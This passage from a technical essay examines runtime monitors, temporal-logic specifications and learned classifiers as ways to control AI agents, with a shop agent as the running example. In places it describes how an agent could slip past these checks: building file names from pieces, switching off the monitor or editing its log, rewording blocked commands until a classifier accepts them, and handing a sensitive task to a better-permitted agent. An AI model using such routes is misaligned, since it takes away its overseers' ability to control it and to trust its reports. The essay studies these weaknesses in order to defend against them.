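| `grep "rm" orders/notes.txt` | searches a file for the letters "rm" | blocks | allows |

A longer list of forbidden words would catch some of these cases, but a script can assemble a file name from pieces or download the code that deletes the file. No program can determine, for every possible script, whether running it will delete a file just by analyzing its text, because such a program could also solve the halting problem.

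Programs on Linux delete files through a small number of system calls, which are requests to the operating system. A monitor that intercepts these calls receives the same kind of request in all five cases of deletion, and can refuse it while the file still exists. The formula stays simple, G ¬deleteOrder. But each step of the trace is now a system call instead of an agent action, and a single command can make thousands of system calls. The shop would have to keep a separate trace of agent actions for requirement D, because its deadline of three actions would otherwise pass almost immediately.

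One ContrAgent proposition tests whether the file paths in a call are within a permitted set. This works well for tools that take a path as an argument. With a shell, the monitor would have to work out the paths from the command text, which brings back the original difficulty.

Rules on effects are also limited, because a monitor can check only the effects it can observe. If the agent deletes a file on another company's server, the shop's operating system registers only network traffic, probably encrypted. A monitor at the network boundary can detect that a message was sent and to which address, but checking what the message means is harder. An agent with administrator rights could also switch off the monitor or change its log. Xiao and colleagues assume that the surrounding software reports events accurately, and they do not address how to protect that reporting. SOPBench, τ-bench and AgentDojo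 all give the agent a fixed set of named tools, so good results on them do not show that a monitor would work as well when the agent uses a shell.

### Tasks that nobody wrote rules for

Some rules carry over to new tasks unchanged. "Every file the agent opens must eventually be closed" applies even to files created after the rule was written, because *AgentLTL* lets its quantifiers range over values found in the trace. ContrAgent's rules also work with a new language model, as long as the tools stay the same.

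A new kind of action is harder to cover. Suppose the shop adds a tool that gives customers store credit. The proposition "refund" is false for this call, so an agent can issue 500 dollars in credit without approval and still satisfy A to D. Blocking every tool that no proposition mentions would be safe, but it would remove much of the reason for having an open-ended agent. An agent with a shell can also write new tools for itself.

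To write requirements for a particular task, someone must already know how to do it. The *AgentLTL* benchmark derives its constraints from correct traces. This works well for scoring an agent on known procedures, but it can't produce constraints for a task whose solution nobody has written down.

### Several agents at once

With several agents, there may be no single ordered trace to check. Suppose refunds in a customer session may total at most 100 dollars, and two agents working in that session each propose a 60-dollar refund at the same moment. Each agent's monitor reads a total of zero, adds 60 and allows the call, so the customer receives 120 dollars. To prevent this, the monitors need a shared counter that reserves the amount for one call before checking the next, which means refund requests must be checked one at a time.

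Allegrini and colleagues describe further failures that arise when agents use one protocol to call tools and another to delegate work to each other:

- Agent A passes a task to agent B, which passes it back, and the cycle continues forever.
- An agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to one that has access.
- An agent writes a report before another has confirmed that the data are ready.

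A rule can prevent the endless cycle by limiting how many times agents may pass on a task. ContrAgent has a counter for this, so the rule could be G(depth ≤ 5). To catch the second failure, the log has to preserve who started the task across every delegation, because the agent that makes the call has permission and would pass a check on its own. An ordinary precedence requirement covers the third failure once both agents' steps are in one log.

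A separate contract for each agent might avoid the need for a joint model, whose number of states multiplies with every agent. Ten agents with five states each could have about 9.8 million combined states. But suppose one contract requires the refund agent to confirm a refund once the accounts agent has closed the case, and another requires the accounts agent to close the case once the refund agent has confirmed. Both agents can then wait forever without violating their contracts. Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of contracts to future work.

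### Harmless calls that lead to a dead end

Without an environment model, a monitor can check only the next call or, at best, whether some continuation of the trace would satisfy the formulas. That continuation may be impossible in the actual environment, as in the mail service example.

Suppose the shop stores old invoices in an encrypted archive, with one copy of the key on the server and another in a password vault. The shop requires the agent to eventually send every requested invoice, G(request → F invoice), and a customer asks for an old one. While freeing up space, the agent deletes the server's copy of the key, which is harmless because the vault has another. Later, in a routine cleanup, it clears expired entries from the vault, including the remaining copy. Nobody can now decrypt the invoice, so every real continuation violates the rule.

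The monitor's verdict remains "currently violated" after the deletions, because the automaton still has a transition for sending the invoice. Agent-C would find a compliant continuation in which the agent sends the invoice next, since no formula connects the invoice to the key. A shield would block the deletion of the last copy if its environment model included both copies.

The shop could add a rule against deleting the last copy of a key. But whoever writes this rule has to know that the archive depends on the key, and writing it puts a small piece of an environment model into the specification. With four tools, a designer might find all such dependencies. A server contains far more of them, and many are undocumented.

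Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but many requirements concern outcomes.

### Requirements that have no simple test

"Stay within the authorised scope" is easy to write in temporal logic as G inScope, but the proposition inScope is hard to define. The scope depends on what the user asked for, which differs between sessions and is often left partly unstated. In 2026, Anthropic and other developers reported that their agents had taken actions beyond what users or operators intended.

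A development team can replace a vague requirement with a proxy, such as "the agent changes only files in the folder the user named". A monitor can check this, but the proxy forbids necessary changes in other folders and allows the agent to delete everything in the named one. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match human judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

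"Do not deceive" is harder still, because a statement can mislead without being false. "Your refund has been approved" is true even if the payment system later rejected the payment, but a customer who reads it will probably expect money. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of a real photograph shown out of context. To test for deception, a monitor would need to know the facts and what the reader is likely to conclude. A specification could instead forbid the agent to say anything it believes to be false, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model. Some requirements of this kind are also hyperproperties, because checking them requires comparing what the agent told different customers.

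The shop can still make parts of the requirement testable by restricting how the agent communicates. For example, the payment system could generate every refund confirmation from a fixed template after the money has gone out. A monitor could then enforce the rule that these confirmations come only after a successful payment. The rule would not cover the agent's free text.

### A learned classifier as a proposition

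Another option is to let a trained model decide whether a step is in scope, and use its answer as an atomic proposition. Dalrymple and colleagues include this among their ways of writing specifications, with logic at the top level and neural networks defining the concepts that are hard to define by hand. The formula stays exact, but the model can misclassify a step and so give the proposition the wrong truth value.

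Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a classifier that gives an idea of what rates are achievable. It judges tool calls against a description of the trusted environment, more than 20 rules about what to block, and a list of exceptions. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's evaluation:

| Test | First stage alone | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, among 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
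| Real actions beyond the user's intent missed, among 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send out confidential data missed, among 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but causes more misses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this check has run by default on four subscription plans since August 2026.

Suppose a session consists of 1,000 harmless steps, and the classifier wrongly flags each with probability 0.004. The expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.004 = 4. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

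1 − (1 − 0.004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

If the shop scored the session with G inScope, it would therefore almost certainly record a violation that did not happen. To keep the probability of a false violation below 5%, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to be at most about one in 19,500 harmless calls. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier was that good, testers would need about 58,000 harmless calls without a single false alarm.

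The number of misses grows with the number of forbidden actions the agent attempts, not with the total number of steps. The table gives the probability that at least one forbidden action gets through, again assuming independence. The middle column uses the classifier's 11% miss rate from a later Anthropic study, which Hyrax reports. In that study, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands.

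| Forbidden actions attempted | 5.7% missed | 11% missed | 17% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 11% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 44% | 61% |
| 10 | 44% | 69% | 84% |

The last column is the least certain because it covers only 52 actions. The observed rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the probability of an error at another. Real agents often repeat the same calls. If the 1,000 harmless steps were 100 different calls made ten times each, and the classifier always gave the same answer to the same call, the probability of any false alarm would fall from 98% to 33%. The expected number of false alarms would still be 4, but they would come in groups of ten.

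The same effect is more worrying for misses. If the agent tries ten variants of a command that all exploit one blind spot, the probability of any miss may be only 17%, but then all ten get through. A miss is more likely if the agent rewords a blocked command until the classifier accepts it, because the agent is then searching for blind spots. Hyrax reports that the classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. This supports using one rate for all steps, but does not show that the errors are independent. Human testers blocked only 13.6% of the same commands, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

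Even if errors at different steps are not independent, the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the error probabilities at each step. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.004 per step gives a sum of 4, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. A rate of one in 20,000 gives a bound of 5%.

Temporal operators can also make a brief error permanent. Suppose a classifier reads the customer's messages and decides whether the customer has consented to a refund, and the rule is ¬refund W consent. A missed consent only delays the refund until the customer repeats it, but a false detection satisfies the rule permanently, so the monitor will allow every later refund. With a false-positive rate of 1% per message and 20 messages before the customer agrees, a false detection occurs in 18% of sessions if errors are independent. The shop could reduce the damage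 by requiring consent immediately before each refund, or by having the customer press a button to consent.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of formal specifications. A world model would predict the consequences of an AI system's outputs, a specification would define which consequences are acceptable, and a verifier would prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't. A shield already has this structure, with its environment automaton as the world model and the algorithm that computes the winning region as the verifier. The proposal would extend this structure to systems that deal with people, software and biology. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for any important requirement, not only for the class of properties that Alpern and Schneider defined.

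Their case rests on the limits of testing, since testers can overlook a serious failure and an attacker may be better at finding one. Their analogy is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

A guarantee proved in a model still depends on how well the model matches the world. In the simplest calculation, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it over n real steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this minimum is 37% for ε = 0.001, 90% for ε = 0.0001 and 99% for ε = 0.00001. This formula applies when ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step,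 the guaranteed minimum is 1 − nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001.

Dickson doubts that anyone can build adequate models of the most serious threats in the near term. His example of what verification achieves today is the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software. Engineers proved that it was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. On the analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Predicting whether a new virus harms people would be far harder. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says such proposals ask for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

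Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than theirs. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may contain probabilities, so the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. Another commenter on Dickson's essay notes that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrow requirements, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain listed pathogens, which can be checked without simulating a human body. Dickson's objection still applies to the broader requirement that no sequence ever cause harm, and he argues that an estimated failure rate of even 1% would be much less useful than a guarantee. The dispute is therefore partly about how small and how trustworthy a bound on the failure rate must be to count as a guarantee.

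Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the position paper, replies in the comments on the essay that engineers can design systems for verification, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. An untrusted AI could then submit a program along with a proof, and a simple trusted checker would accept or reject the proof. For the shop, this would mean replacing the shell with a small set of tools whose effects are known. A critic in the same discussion accepts that programs can come with proofs of their own behaviour, but asks how anyone could prove that a series of ordinary requests will not trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. Such a proof would need a specification of every system the program might affect.

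A partial model is more realistic for the shop than for Dickson's biological examples, because much of the shop's environment is software. The shop can read its database instead of measuring a body, and it can test how its payment system handles a refund. Customers are still hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving their behaviour open and requiring the specification to hold for everything a person might do. A shield treats an environment with several possible outcomes in the same way. This works for a rule such as A, because no message from a customer can grant an approval. For "do not deceive", the model would have to describe how people form beliefs. If the model allowed a reader to draw any conclusion from any message, an agent could satisfy the rule only by sending no messages.

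Critics press this point in comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay from early 2025 that defends the approach. One asks how to construct a model that covers all of human psychology, or how to specify that an AI will not exploit that psychology. Another dismisses the idea that such models could be both sound and useful, and favours monitoring at run time, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last argument is weak because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, and a monitor can check the model's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their example of a self-driving car, along with a backup system that takes over when an assumption fails.

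They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must have one. That may be true, but a model inside a neural network is not open to human inspection, and they concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict in models of human behaviour.

Recent work has not settled the question. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits are fundamental, partly because even simple forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. That result alone need not rule out practical tools. Testing whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard, and programs routinely do it for small specifications. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people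 can analyse formally, with a measured error between the model and the environment. But a learned model faces the difficulty of the two imaginary shops, because the data may not include a rare event.

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of such a model. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can carry over into decisions. A model that predicted 999 of the server's 1,000 file operations correctly could still be wrong about the one that deletes the last copy of the key.
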